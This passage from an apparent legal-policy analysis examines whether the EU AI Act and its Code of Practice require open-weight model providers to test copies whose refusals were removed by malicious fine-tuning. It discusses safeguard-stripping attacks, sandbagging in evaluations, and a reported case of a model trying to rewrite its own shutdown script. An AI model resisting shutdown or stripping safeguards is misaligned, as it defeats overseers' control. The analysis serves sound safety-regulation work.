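One passage in the guidelines suggests that the Commission thinks so too. The Commission justifies placing Article 55 duties on modifiers above the one-third threshold on the grounds that the original provider "cannot reasonably foresee" how such large modifications will change the systemic risk. That reason would be odd if original providers never had to consider what outsiders might do to their models. It implies that they must consider smaller modifications whose effects they can foresee.

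This is an inference from a passage about modifiers, and the Commission has not stated it explicitly. The passage would also make sense if the Commission expects small modifications to leave systemic risk much as it was, so that there is nothing to foresee. That assumption is fair when a hospital trains a model on clinical notes, but OpenAI's biology tests on gpt-oss-120b showed that it is a poor one when someone removes a model's refusals.

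If the inference is sound, the line also limits what the original provider has to anticipate. The provider of the model in the example would not have to foresee the effects of an attack that used more than about $4.7 million of computation. All the published attacks on safeguards described so far cost far less than that. The limit works less well for gpt-oss-120b, because it falls at $1.4 million, which is within the budget that OpenAI itself thought realistic.

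Hacker and Holweg would instead have the original provider test the unmodified model with standard benchmarks in a generic setting, and have the modifier test the modified model in the setting where people will use it. This division would fit the narrow reading of Article 55. It makes sense when an insurer adapts a model for its customers, because the insurer knows the setting and the provider does not, but a malicious modifier will not run the second test.

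Elsewhere in the same article, Hacker and Holweg give a good reason for putting the work on the original provider in that case. Discussing whether models that only write code should count as general-purpose, they argue that the law should place duties on whoever can prevent harm at the lowest cost. That is usually the original developer, who has the most technical capacity and can act once, whereas a thousand downstream companies would each have to act. The argument is even stronger when some of the downstream parties are criminals.

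### Who pays for the harm

The Commission states that its guidelines apply only to the AI Act, not to liability law. They therefore don't determine who compensates the victims if someone uses a maliciously fine-tuned copy to hurt people. A provider could comply with the Act and still face a claim for damages, or breach it without owing anyone compensation.

Hacker and Holweg describe two main routes to compensation. One is the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must write into national law by December 2026. It covers death, injury, damage to consumers' property and loss of their data. Under the directive, a person who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and makes it available on the market becomes a manufacturer too. The other route is national tort law, which also covers harms such as defamation. Liability there usually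 depends on whether the defendant took reasonable care.

Hacker and Holweg would divide liability between the original provider and the modifier by comparing the two models' outputs. If the original does not produce the harmful output in a statistically significant number of tests, the modification must be the cause, and only the modifier would be liable. If the original does produce it, the original provider would be liable. Where both contributed, the victim may be able to recover the full amount from either. They also suggest a voluntary repository of unmodified models so that courts can run the comparison. For an open-weight model, the published weights already make the comparison possible.

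Applied mechanically to a copy stripped of its refusals, the comparison would clear the original provider, since the original refuses and the copy answers. That result seems too lenient, because the knowledge was already in the original weights and the modifier only removed the refusals. The comparison works well when fine-tuning introduces the fault, as in Hacker and Holweg's example of a model that falsely accuses someone of a crime after training on news reports.

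Hacker and Holweg say, however, that a provider may be liable for failing to guard against foreseeable alteration and misuse, and they cite German judgments and a 1995 ruling from Ohio in support. A court that followed this reasoning would ask what the provider could reasonably have done before it published the weights.

The testing duty could also matter in a damages case. Hacker and Holweg expect courts to draw on the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models when they decide what reasonable care requires. In some countries, including Germany and the Netherlands, breaking a law that protects individuals can itself support a claim, and Hacker and Holweg argue that the AI Act is such a law. A provider that skipped malicious fine-tuning could still lose even if it persuaded the court that the fine-tuned copy was not its model, because it had not taken enough care with the original. Its position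 would probably be worse if it had run the test, found a serious danger and published the weights anyway, because its own records would show that it knew about the danger.

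## What does the Code of Practice ask for?

A provider that follows the Code of Practice will usually have to fine-tune an open-weight model as an attacker would before publishing the weights. It can skip this only if simpler tests show that the model is far too weak to be dangerous. This requirement follows from several provisions taken together. They are in the Code's chapter on systemic-risk models, the *Safety & Security Chapter* (European Commission, 2025), which independent experts drafted.

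### Which versions of the model count

The objection that a stripped copy is somebody else's model has less force under the Code than under the Act, because the chapter's glossary defines "model" broadly. In risk assessment, the word generally refers to all the versions that together make up the systemic risk. These include the most advanced versions, the same versions with few or no safeguards ("safety mitigations" in the Code), and widely used versions. A provider that assessed only the version that refuses harmful requests would therefore leave out part of what the Code means by "model".

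The definition most naturally covers versions that the provider has made itself, such as a "helpful-only" model, which complies with every request. It does not clearly cover copies that other people make. But a helpful-only model behaves much like a copy whose refusals someone else has removed, so a provider can learn a good deal about such copies by testing its own helpful-only model.

The provider must next identify the risks. It must always consider four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks; loss of control over the model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For each risk it identifies, it writes scenarios of how the harm could occur. Appendix 1.3.3 lists factors that can create risk, including the release strategy, the number and capacity of malicious actors, and "vulnerability to adversarial removal of guardrails".

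That list does not require a test. But if a provider publishes its model's weights, a credible misuse scenario would almost have to include an attacker who removes the model's refusals. The scenario matters because it determines how hard the provider has to push the model in testing.

### Measuring what the model can do

Appendix 3.2 is the first provision that could require a fine-tuning test. It covers elicitation, which means bringing out a model's full capabilities so that testers can measure them. Signatories must use at least state-of-the-art techniques that reduce the risk of underestimating the model, including the risk that it deliberately underperforms. The appendix gives fine-tuning as one example, along with better prompts, extra tools and more computation when the model answers.

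The Code requires signatories to "at least" match the elicitation capabilities of the misuse actors in the risk scenario. If a model's weights are public, those actors can fine-tune it, so a provider that tested it only with prompts would fall below this minimum. The appendix mentions fine-tuning as an example, which alone would not oblige providers to do it, but prompt-only testing would be insufficient even without that example.

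The glossary also indicates how far the fine-tuning should go. It describes elicitation as work to "systematically enhance" a model's capabilities, in order to measure the full range that "can likely be attained". If the attacker in the scenario has biology data and money for computing, the tester would have to try training on such data as well as removing refusals. Article 55 gives weaker support for that kind of test, so the Code probably asks for more here than a court would read into the Act.

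Appendix 3.4 requires that testers have adequate access to the model, including, where appropriate, its gradients and the version with the fewest safeguards. They must also have enough staff to notice refusals that artificially lower the scores, and enough time to do the testing. Under the appendix, 20 business days is adequate in most cases. OpenAI's malicious fine-tuning of gpt-oss-120b would easily fit within these provisions.

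### Testing whether the safeguards hold

The second route is Appendix 3.3, under which signatories test how well their safeguards work, including under "adversarial pressure (e.g. fine-tuning attacks or jailbreaking)". Jailbreaking means getting round a model's refusals with prompts. Measure 5.1 uses the same words in requiring safeguards to be sufficiently robust under such pressure, given the model's release and distribution strategy. A filter on the company's own servers may meet this requirement for a closed model, but not for an open-weight one.

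These phrases are also relevant to the dispute over Article 55, because they show that the experts who drafted the Code regarded fine-tuning as something an adversary does to a model. Measure 3.2 refers to "red-teaming and other methods of adversarial testing", so it treats red teaming as only one kind of adversarial testing, as Annex XI of the Act does.

The amount of testing under Appendix 3.3 depends on how far the provider's decision to release relies on the safeguards. A provider can reduce this testing by assuming that attackers will remove every refusal and arguing that the model is safe enough without them. The provider then has little reason to measure how long the refusals last. But the argument depends entirely on what the model can do without refusals, and Appendix 3.2 still governs how the provider measures that.

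In symbols, let C be the model's score on a test of dangerous capability after full elicitation, m a safety margin, and T the score at which the provider considers the risk unacceptable without safeguards. If

C + m < T

the provider can publish the weights without relying on safeguards, and fine-tuning has entered the assessment through C. If C + m is equal to T or higher, the provider needs safeguards that work, and has to find out whether they survive fine-tuning. For refusals, that second test will nearly always go badly. Filtering the training data has a better chance. The way to test a filter is again to fine-tune the model on the missing material, as O'Brien and colleagues did.

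### Deciding and reporting

Measure 4.1 requires signatories to set measurable risk tiers defined in terms of capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. It also requires a safety margin that allows for under-elicitation, for improvements in capability after the assessment, and for people circumventing or deactivating the safeguards. The margin partly addresses the problem that any malicious fine-tuning test gives only a lower bound on capability, but the measure sets no figure for it and leaves the provider to justify its own.

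Measure 4.2 allows the provider to go ahead only if it finds the risk acceptable. Otherwise it must add safeguards, restrict the release or hold the model back, and then assess the risk again. One option in Measure 5.1 is to offer the model through an interface at first and publish the weights later. Moonshot released Kimi K3 this way, but it had already promised the weights by a certain date, which makes it hard for a company to change its plans based on what it learns in the first weeks.

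The provider sets all of this out in a Model Report and submits it to the AI Office by the time the model reaches the market. If the AI Office considers the provider to be acting in good faith, the provider may submit an interim version first and the full report up to 15 business days later. Measure 7.3 requires the report to compare the risk with safeguards in place to the risk when the model is fully elicited. For an open-weight model, the fully elicited risk is what matters after release. The report must also describe how the provider elicited the model, give the results of all relevant evaluations with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each, and explain the limits of the safeguards.

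The AI Office can therefore tell from the report whether a provider fine-tuned its model and how much effort it put into doing so. Outsiders may not be able to, because Measure 10.2 requires providers to publish only a summary, and only where publication is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk.

### An imagined release

Suppose a company has signed the Code and plans to publish the weights of a model trained with 4 × 10^25 operations. It notifies the Commission and adopts a framework for managing systemic risk. Measure 1.1 requires the framework to be in place at least two weeks before release. For biological risk, the company considers a scenario in which a skilled group removes the model's safeguards, trains it further on biology papers and posts the result for novices to download.

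The company decides that a score of 60 on a virology test would be unacceptable and sets a safety margin of 8 points. The table gives invented results for two versions of the story.

| Stage of testing | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| As released, with refusals | 4 | 4 |
| After removing refusals | 41 | 49 |
| After further training on biology | 46 | 57 |
| With the safety margin added | 54 | 65 |

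Model A stays below 60, so the company can publish the weights without relying on refusals, if the other risks are acceptable too. Model B would also have passed if the company had stopped after removing the refusals, because 49 plus 8 is 57, so the company finds the problem only through the further training. The company could argue that its safeguards make up the difference, but it would have to test them under Appendix 3.3, and a few hours of fine-tuning would probably defeat them. The company would have to keep Model B's weights private, or remove the relevant material from the training data and start again.

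Appendix 3.5 also requires tests by qualified evaluators independent of the company before either release. The company can go ahead without them if it has searched early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody suitable. It must then account for the extra uncertainty when making its decision.

The company now also has a retrained copy of Model B that is more dangerous than the original. Commitment 6 requires the company to protect a model's weights until they are public or securely deleted. Versions count separately here, so publishing the original should not end the duty to protect the retrained copy. But the commitment exempts any model whose capabilities are inferior to those of at least one open-weight model, and the Code does not specify which capabilities to compare. A copy trained narrowly on virology might be worse than an open-weight rival at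 most things but better at virology, the capability that matters here, so it is unclear whether the exemption would apply. Appendix 3.4 separately calls for appropriate security when testers get deeper access to a model.

After releasing Model A, the company has to monitor how people use it and give independent evaluators free access. Publishing the weights is one accepted form of access. The evaluators are also meant to get the version with the fewest safeguards, which the company could provide through an interface it controls to avoid publishing that version.

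### How much discretion the wording leaves

Testing an open-weight model only against jailbreaking is hard to defend under the Code, though it may well be enough for a closed model. A provider could point out that "e.g. fine-tuning attacks or jailbreaking" gives two examples joined by "or", but the robustness under adversarial pressure that they illustrate is itself required. The Code introduces it with "including", which the glossary defines as introducing a required minimum. Measure 5.1 then ties the standard to the release strategy, and publishing the weights makes fine-tuning attacks possible.

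The word "appropriate", which appears throughout the chapter, gives providers more discretion. The glossary defines it as suitable and necessary for assessing or mitigating systemic risk. A provider therefore cannot dismiss a test as inappropriate merely because it is expensive, but it can argue that the test is unnecessary. The chapter's recitals support this argument for weak models, since they call for scrutiny in proportion to the risk and accept a method below the state of the art if it can "conclusively" rule the risk out. If a helpful-only version of a model does no better than chance on questions about pathogens, a million-dollar fine-tuning run would add little. The argument weakens as a model approaches the danger level, because it becomes harder to show that testing without fine-tuning is conclusive.

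A provider can weaken the test more easily through the scenario. Appendix 3.2 requires the provider to match the misuse actors in the scenario, but the provider writes the scenario. A provider that assumes a lone amateur with $200 has to do much less than OpenAI did when it assumed an attacker with a seven-figure budget. The Code sets no minimum for this attacker. Its provisions on stealing weights do describe one kind of attacker, a team comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million. The chapter doesn't apply that figure to elicitation, although someone willing to steal a model's weights would presumably also pay to retrain them.

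The AI Office can challenge an implausible scenario, because the chapter's recitals require signatories to interpret every measure in light of its aim of assessing and mitigating systemic risk. This requirement is useful in an argument between experts, but less so to an official who has to prove that a scenario was wrong rather than optimistic.

Providers whose models trail the best ones can also argue for less testing, because the Act and the Code both require a systemic risk to be specific to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The experts who led the drafting of the Code wrote in an accompanying statement that they had assumed only 5 to 15 providers would be subject to the systemic-risk duties. They urged the Commission to say that these duties apply only to risks at the frontier of capabilities. If it did, a company releasing weights some months behind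 the leaders might have to do much less testing. Until then, the Code requires any signatory with a systemic-risk model to include the four named risks in its assessment.

### Models that are "similarly safe or safer"

Appendix 2 reduces some duties when a new model is no riskier than a "safe reference model". The reference model must either have been through the Code's full process or have been on the market before the Commission published the chapter in July 2025. The provider must know the reference model in detail and have no other reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. The new model must score no higher on general and risk-specific benchmarks, apart from negligible differences. It must also raise no materially different risk scenario and have no known difference in capabilities, tendencies or safeguards that would foreseeably increase the risk.

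A provider that meets these conditions does not have to use independent evaluators before release or give them free access afterwards. It also does not have to update its report every six months or publish a summary of it. But it is not exempt from Appendix 3.2 or 3.3, so it still has to elicit the model fully and test any safeguards it relies on. The benchmarks it uses to qualify for the exemptions must also follow Measure 3.2 and so, apparently, meet the same standard of elicitation.

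A company also can't easily use a closed model as the reference for an open one. OpenAI relied partly on gpt-oss-120b scoring below o3. That would not have been enough under Appendix 2, because publishing weights lets strangers retrain the model out of the company's sight, a scenario that o3 did not create.

An older open-weight model is a more convenient reference. Mistral, for example, could in principle use its own Mistral Large 2 from 2024 as the reference for a later model that was no more capable, whether or not anyone had ever maliciously fine-tuned Mistral Large 2. This may not matter much in practice, because few companies will want to publish a flagship model that is no better than one from 2024. But Appendix 2 also disregards minor increases in capability that do not materially raise the risk, and a model that qualifies can serve as the reference for the next one once it has completed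 the Code's process. Over time, small increases could add up to a large one, much as Wallace and colleagues feared for open-weight releases in general. The appendix requires a wide safety margin in these comparisons, which makes this slower but still possible.

### How the wording changed between drafts

The European Commission's *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2024) announced the first draft on 14 November 2024. That draft listed the "potential to remove guardrails" among the sources of systemic risk, in nearly the same words as recital 110 of the Act. Later versions kept the idea, but only some mentioned fine-tuning in the binding text.

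| Version | Does the elicitation provision mention fine-tuning? | Does the provision on safeguards mention fine-tuning attacks? |
|---|---|---|
| Second draft, December 2024 | Yes, as an example | No |
| Third draft, March 2025 | Only in text proposed for a recital | No |
| Final text, July 2025 | Yes, as an example | Yes, as an example |

In some ways the second draft was the most demanding. The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) called for testers to match the "realistic elicitation capabilities" of potential misuse actors, and its examples included fine-tuning, disabling safeguards and using helpful-only models. For the most severe risks, companies were to put roughly as much effort into elicitation as into their leading research projects outside safety. A proposed indicator set the target at 75 per cent of the engineering hours spent on the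 largest such project. No later version specified the expected effort as concretely.

The same draft would have used licences to deal with open releases. A company that published its model but did not build products with it would have had to enforce licence terms requiring licensees to test the model in their own systems. Such terms might have worked for a licensee such as an insurer, but an attacker would have ignored them.

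The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (March 2025) dropped both ideas. According to its notes, counting engineering hours did not suit the size and structure of many providers and would not have been sufficient anyway. The draft made collecting information through licences optional. It also removed a duty to monitor models after retirement, which the notes describe as hard to carry out "especially for open-weights models".

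The third draft still required testers to match misuse actors, but added that some of those actors might be unable to bring out everything a model could do. However, it also asked for the upper limit of the model's "current and reasonably foreseeable capabilities", and required risk scenarios to account for foreseeable misuse, including wilful misuse. The final text has neither phrase. Its measure on scenarios requires only that they be "appropriate", which is one reason a provider can now choose a weak attacker.

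The lighter route for similar models also came to cover more models. In March it covered only models that a provider had derived directly from a safe one, for example by compressing or fine-tuning it, and it excluded changes that foreseeably weakened safeguards. The drafters warned that too broad a definition could open "a big loop-hole" and asked for criticism. The final version also covers unrelated models, but has stricter conditions on what the provider must know about the safe reference model.

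The explicit references to fine-tuning attacks in Measure 5.1 and Appendix 3.3 were therefore added late, between March and July 2025. It is not clear from the public record who asked for them. The drafters received 354 responses to a survey on the first draft and 336 on the second, and in their notes they attribute changes to "stakeholders" without naming any. The digital-rights organisation CDT (2024) drew attention to open-source projects with little money in its comments on the first draft, but its main complaint was that the list of risks treated discrimination too narrowly. Small open-source developers would have welcomed some of the changes to the second draft, but not the addition of fine-tuning attacks. That addition fits better with the concerns of safety researchers, though this is a guess based on its content.

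### Signatories, Meta and everyone else

Signing the Code gives a provider an agreed way to show the AI Office that it complies with Article 55, but it does not create a legal presumption of compliance or change what the article requires. A signatory that publishes the weights of a powerful model after testing it only with prompts has broken its commitment under the Code, and can no longer rely on the Code as evidence that it met that part of its duty. The Commission would still have to base any fine on a breach of the Act.

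BABL AI's *Second Draft of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice Released* lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Aleph Alpha, Mistral and Google DeepMind as having committed to the Code. Among these companies, the provisions on fine-tuning matter most to Mistral, because it has published the weights of models near or above the threshold. The list covers only major developers and includes no Chinese company, which is only weak evidence that Moonshot, DeepSeek or Alibaba has not signed.

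Meta declined to sign the Code but remains subject to Article 55 for models such as Llama 3.1 405B. Companies that don't sign can show compliance by other appropriate methods, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #19* (2024), a law firm's briefing on the first draft, compares this arrangement to "comply or explain" because the company has to demonstrate that its alternative is adequate, and the Commission assesses it.

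Meta could argue that the Code goes beyond the Act. Freshfields thought the first draft introduced obligations the Act does not contain, and the final text's standard for elicitation may be an example. Meta might use this argument to avoid a test that tries to teach Llama new virology. The argument would be much harder to use against a test that only removes the model's refusals, because Article 55 requires Meta to assess the risk from the capabilities this exposes, whether or not it has signed the Code.

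Freshfields also expected the final Code to heavily influence how the Commission interprets the Act. If so, a company that has not signed will probably have to explain why it did not fine-tune its open-weight model when testing it, as its competitors had agreed to do. It could not explain this by producing a log of prompts that the released version refused.

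## Is malicious fine-tuning part of the state of the art in testing?

Among developers of large open-weight models, only OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab, an American start-up, are known to have reported fine-tuning a model before release to find out the worst it could do. Malicious fine-tuning is probably still part of the state of the art, because the Code of Practice defines that term by the forefront of research rather than by what most companies do. But researchers have not yet agreed on how to run the test.

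### Best practice and the state of the art

The glossary of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* defines "best practice" as the methods "accepted amongst providers" of systemic-risk models as the best for assessing and mitigating those risks. It defines the "state of the art" as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice". An official can find out what best practice is by asking the companies, but their answers will not settle what the state of the art is, since a method can be at the forefront when only one company or university laboratory uses it.

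For testing, Appendix 3.2 of the Code requires elicitation that is "at least" state of the art, which is a higher standard than best practice. A signatory therefore can't defend a prompt-only test of an open-weight model by pointing out that its rivals do the same. If best practice were enough, the companies could keep the standard low by all declining to run an expensive test.

German law has long made a similar distinction. In its 1978 *Kalkar* decision, about a nuclear reactor, the Federal Constitutional Court contrasted two standards that a law can set for technology. The "generally recognised rules" are those most practitioners accept, which the court said always lag behind technical progress. The "state of the art" is at the front of technical development and doesn't depend on general acceptance. The Code's two definitions are close to this German usage, though EU law need not follow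 it.

The AI Act uses the phrase "state of the art" without defining it, and the Code's definition does not bind companies that haven't signed. Meta, which hasn't, could argue that Article 55 requires only protocols "reflecting" the state of the art, which sounds looser than the Code's "at least". The difference is probably small, because in ordinary English "state of the art" already means the most advanced stage a technique has reached.

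### What developers have published

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, whose 22 authors include four from the UK AI Security Institute, found that the technical reports for most frontier open-weight models include no test of a tampered version. The only exception it names is OpenAI's gpt-oss. Thinking Machines Lab's Inkling, released in July 2026, is now a second exception.

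| Developer | Model or document | Test with altered weights? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | gpt-oss-120b, August 2025 | Yes, with refusals removed and further training in biology and cybersecurity |
| Thinking Machines Lab | Inkling, July 2026 | Yes, with refusals suppressed, and a fine-tuning study |
| Meta | Code World Model, report of May 2026 | No, but Meta intends to explore it |
| DeepSeek | Risk policy, December 2026 | None mentioned in press reports, though DeepSeek will test without its server-side filters |
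| Moonshot, Alibaba, Z.ai, Mistral, Google (Gemma), NVIDIA | Open-weight models in general | None known to *Open Technical Problems* |

The last row is weaker evidence than the others because it is based on a general statement about the field. A company may have run a test and kept it private, or described one in a later model card. The evidence is slightly stronger for Moonshot, because Hadley said in July 2026 that no outsider knew how resistant Kimi K3 was, which suggests that the company had published nothing on the question by then.

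Thinking Machines Lab has shown that this kind of test is feasible on a model much larger than gpt-oss-120b. Its Inkling model has 975 billion parameters, about eight times as many. According to the *Inkling Model Card* (2026), the company used "refusal-suppressed variants" to estimate what the model could do without its safeguards in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), the company adds that it ran a fine-tuning study to bring out worst-case capabilities and gave four outside organisations early access to the model. It concluded that the release was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models.

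The model card doesn't give scores for the variants or explain how the company suppressed the refusals, so readers can't tell how hard the company tried. It is also unclear whether the law required any of this. Inkling has 41 billion active parameters, so by the rule of six its training would pass 10^25 operations after about 41 trillion tokens, but the card doesn't give the number of training tokens.

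Meta is the most explicit about leaving out malicious fine-tuning. Its *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) covers a 32-billion-parameter coding model, which is almost certainly too small to be a systemic-risk model, since it would have to be trained on about 52 trillion tokens to pass the threshold. Meta put a good deal of work into elicitation by other means. It tried a range of system prompts (standing instructions that come before the user's question), reported the best result, and let each model write answers of up to 65,536 tokens. It did not fine-tune the model maliciously because it assumed that a potential attacker would not be an expert in developing language models.

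That assumption leaves out the expert who removes a model's safeguards and posts the modified copy for everyone else. Meta accepts that a more comprehensive evaluation of hacking ability would include malicious fine-tuning. It also noticed "soft refusals" from gpt-oss-120b, one of the models it used for comparison. The model would describe in general terms how to solve a hacking challenge without attempting it, which may have contributed to its score of zero on the hardest challenges. Meta concluded that its own model added no frontier risk partly by comparing it with models like this one, so a comparison model's refusals can also distort the assessment.

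DeepSeek's risk policy, published on 3 December 2026, treats open release and online service as separate decisions. *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026) reports that every model DeepSeek plans to release openly must be tested without the filters on the company's own servers. The tests cover cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, nearly the same four risks that the Code requires every signatory to consider.

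ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) says DeepSeek's policy sorts models into three tiers for each kind of risk. A model weaker than the best existing open-weight model can go through the standard procedure. One that matches or beats it needs extra analysis, mitigation and an ethics committee's approval. When a model reaches the level of the leading closed models in any of the four areas, DeepSeek will publish its weights only if it can document a safety margin. DeepSeek is to state in future model cards which risks it evaluated and why it decided to publish.

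Testing without server-side filters is an improvement. ChinaTechNews reports that when the safety organisation Concordia AI tested a DeepSeek model, the model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40 per cent of the time without the provider's filters and 12 per cent of the time with them. But switching off the filters doesn't change the weights, so the model still refuses whatever DeepSeek trained it to refuse. Neither ChinaTechNews nor 凤凰网's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026) mentions a test in which DeepSeek removes those refusals or trains the model further. DeepSeek's policy does allow such a test, since 凤凰网 reports that the company's evaluations are to cover the effectiveness of its mitigations as well as capabilities and tendencies.

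The usual safety scores are a poor guide to how altered copies of a model will behave. In Thinking Machines Lab's model card, Inkling and five open-weight models from NVIDIA, Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek all scored between 98.5 and 99.8 per cent for safety on StrongREJECT, the set of harmful requests that TamperBench also uses. Every model that Hossain and colleagues tested gave harmful answers at a high rate after the worst tampering, though those models were all older and mostly far smaller. The six models' StrongREJECT scores therefore give almost no indication of which was safest to publish.

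### What government testers did

Governments have also tested open-weight models, and their best-known assessments did not modify the weights either. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Kimi K3's hacking ability in July 2026 and published their results on 23 July, four days before the weights came out.

The first test, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser, and measures how far it gets towards a working attack. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) report a score of 32 per cent for K3 and 24 per cent for Z.ai's GLM-5.2, previously the open-weight model with the strongest hacking skills. The leading American models averaged 76.2 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. On average, they gained the ability to run any code,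 the most serious outcome, on 20 of the 41 flaws, while K3 did so on none.

The second test simulated an attack on a company network with about 20 machines and no defenders. The attack had 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the most capable American models averaged 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, whereas the two best closed models had completed it in six and seven of ten. This shows that K3 can complete the attack but not how reliably, because one success in ten is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from below 1 per cent to about 45 per cent.

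UK AISI / CAISI tested the closed American models with their system-level safeguards switched off, to reduce refusals and measure the most the models could do. The same reasoning supports removing an open-weight model's refusals before testing it. This was unnecessary for K3 in this evaluation because its safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or network attacks.

The assessment mentions no fine-tuning. Before 27 July the agencies could not have retrained K3 without Moonshot's help, and they say the way the model was hosted limited them to a selection of tests. By the time they updated their account on 12 August, anyone could download the weights, but the account still reports no test of an altered version.

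This omission probably matters little for refusals in cybersecurity. Removing refusals from a model that doesn't refuse should change nothing, and Wallace and colleagues found the same with gpt-oss-120b. But we don't know how much K3 would improve if somebody trained it to write exploits. The Decoder suggests one reason it might improve a good deal. The US science adviser Michael Kratsios has accused Moonshot of training K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable model. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so such outputs would contain few examples of exploits. If that is why K3 does worse at hacking than at other tasks, it may have the aptitude but lack training examples, which an attacker could supply. This is speculation based on an accusation, but a fine-tuning test could check it in a way that a prompt-based test cannot.

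CAISI could more easily have fine-tuned an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2 Thinking, because the weights were already public when it evaluated the model in November 2025. It tested the model's abilities in hacking, software engineering, science and mathematics, and checked in four languages how closely its answers followed the Chinese Communist Party's positions. On Cybench, a set of professional hacking challenges, K2 Thinking solved 40 per cent, compared with 73.5 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5. CAISI reports no fine-tuning and no test of the model's safeguards against misuse.

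A provider could cite these evaluations, but they are weak evidence that government experts do not consider malicious fine-tuning necessary. The K3 assessment was preliminary and covered only hacking, the K2 Thinking evaluation mainly compared Chinese and American capabilities, and neither agency was deciding whether the weights were safe to publish.

### Who decides where the forefront is

One company trying a method does not make it the state of the art. Neither the Act nor the Code explains how to decide which methods qualify, as Eder, Oueslati and colleagues point out in their memo *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management* (2026). They argue that the wider community of experts, including academics and civil society, should decide, and that acceptance by providers shows only that a method is best practice. The Future Society, the think tank that co-wrote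 the memo, published a summary under the same title (2026), which lists peer review and independent reproduction as ways to validate a claim.

Expert opinion is fairly clear that testing needs to include malicious fine-tuning. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) states that assessing the worst-case risk of an open-weight model requires analysing the harm it could do after malicious fine-tuning. *Open Technical Problems* also calls evaluation under tampering necessary, and warns that without common tests of this kind, developers have an incentive to game evaluations with superficial safeguards.

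Eder and colleagues draw on precedents in EU law to propose three criteria for a state-of-the-art measure. The AI Office has not adopted them, but they are a sensible way to check whether malicious fine-tuning qualifies.

The measure must first be available, meaning technically feasible for providers, and malicious fine-tuning clearly is. Two companies have done it, and outside researchers have removed safeguards from the trillion-parameter Kimi K2. A company that can train a systemic-risk model already has the staff and software to fine-tune it. Moonshot built millions of practice environments to train K3, so it could surely run a few more on hacking.

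The burden of malicious fine-tuning must also be proportionate to its effectiveness, though the memo allows costlier measures where the risk is high or uncertain. Removing refusals easily meets this standard, since it is cheap and can change a test result dramatically. Training the model to be more dangerous costs far more, and it added little to what gpt-oss-120b could do. The case for calling such training state of the art is therefore weaker, at least for a model far below the danger level.

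Malicious fine-tuning does worst on the third criterion, verifiability, which requires that outsiders be able to check the results. Developers have good reason not to publish instructions for making a model more dangerous, and The Future Society allows for partial disclosure where openness would create a security risk. OpenAI came reasonably close to meeting the criterion by letting three outside reviewers comment on its methods before release, while Thinking Machines Lab's model card falls well short of it.

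The expert community would thus support a requirement to remove an open-weight model's refusals before measuring its dangerous capabilities, and to consider what further training could add, but it does not support any one method. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* says it remains unclear how to estimate worst-case behaviour rigorously under realistic tampering. This uncertainty is about how far to trust a reassuring result, so it is a reason for a wider safety margin. It doesn't mean that providers have no state of the art to comply with, or make the released version a better guide to what an attacker could do.

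The Code's recitals also recognise other methods as advances in the state of the art if they achieve equal or better safety more efficiently. A signatory must record why it chose the state-of-the-art or more innovative methods it relies on, and give that record to the AI Office on request. For instance, a company that tested an early version of its model that does not refuse requests would have to show that this revealed as much as fine-tuning the final model would have.

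### Whether there is a standard protocol

Article 55 also calls for "standardised protocols and tools". No standard procedure for tampering tests existed when *Open Technical Problems* was written. The European standards bodies (CEN and CENELEC), the international body ISO, the American agency NIST or the AI Office's contractors may yet produce one. If the European bodies included one in a harmonised standard, which they write at the Commission's request, a provider that followed the standard would be presumed to comply with the duties it covers. According to the Code's recitals, signatories may also be able to rely on international standards that cover the same matters.

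The testing duty took effect in August 2025, before any harmonised standard for general-purpose models existed, so "standardised" cannot mean that an official body must first have approved the method. It more naturally means that the procedure is fixed in advance and applied the same way each time. Malicious fine-tuning can meet that description. Evaluators test a fine-tuned copy on the same benchmarks as other models, such as ProtocolQA or ExploitBench, and only the preparation differs.

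A standard would help most with the preparation. It would have to say which kinds of attack to try, on what data and with how many settings. It would also need a unit for the attacker's effort, since researchers differ on whether to count training steps, tokens, computation or human work. TamperBench specifies many of these choices, but it measures refusals more than dangerous skills, and mostly in small models. *Open Technical Problems* describes it and a second public toolkit as useful but says that no framework yet covers the full range of tampering.

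Without common rules, competent teams can get very different results even when they test the same unmodified model. Meta and CAISI both ran OpenAI's gpt-oss on Cybench. Meta gave it ten attempts at each challenge, with 15 minutes for each, and reported that it solved 27.5 per cent. CAISI reported 49.5 per cent. Differences in tools, time limits or the selection of challenges may explain the 22-point gap, but it is nearly as large as the 24-point gap that CAISI found between GPT-5 and gpt-oss. Results for fine-tuned copies could differ even more, because each team would also choose its own attack.

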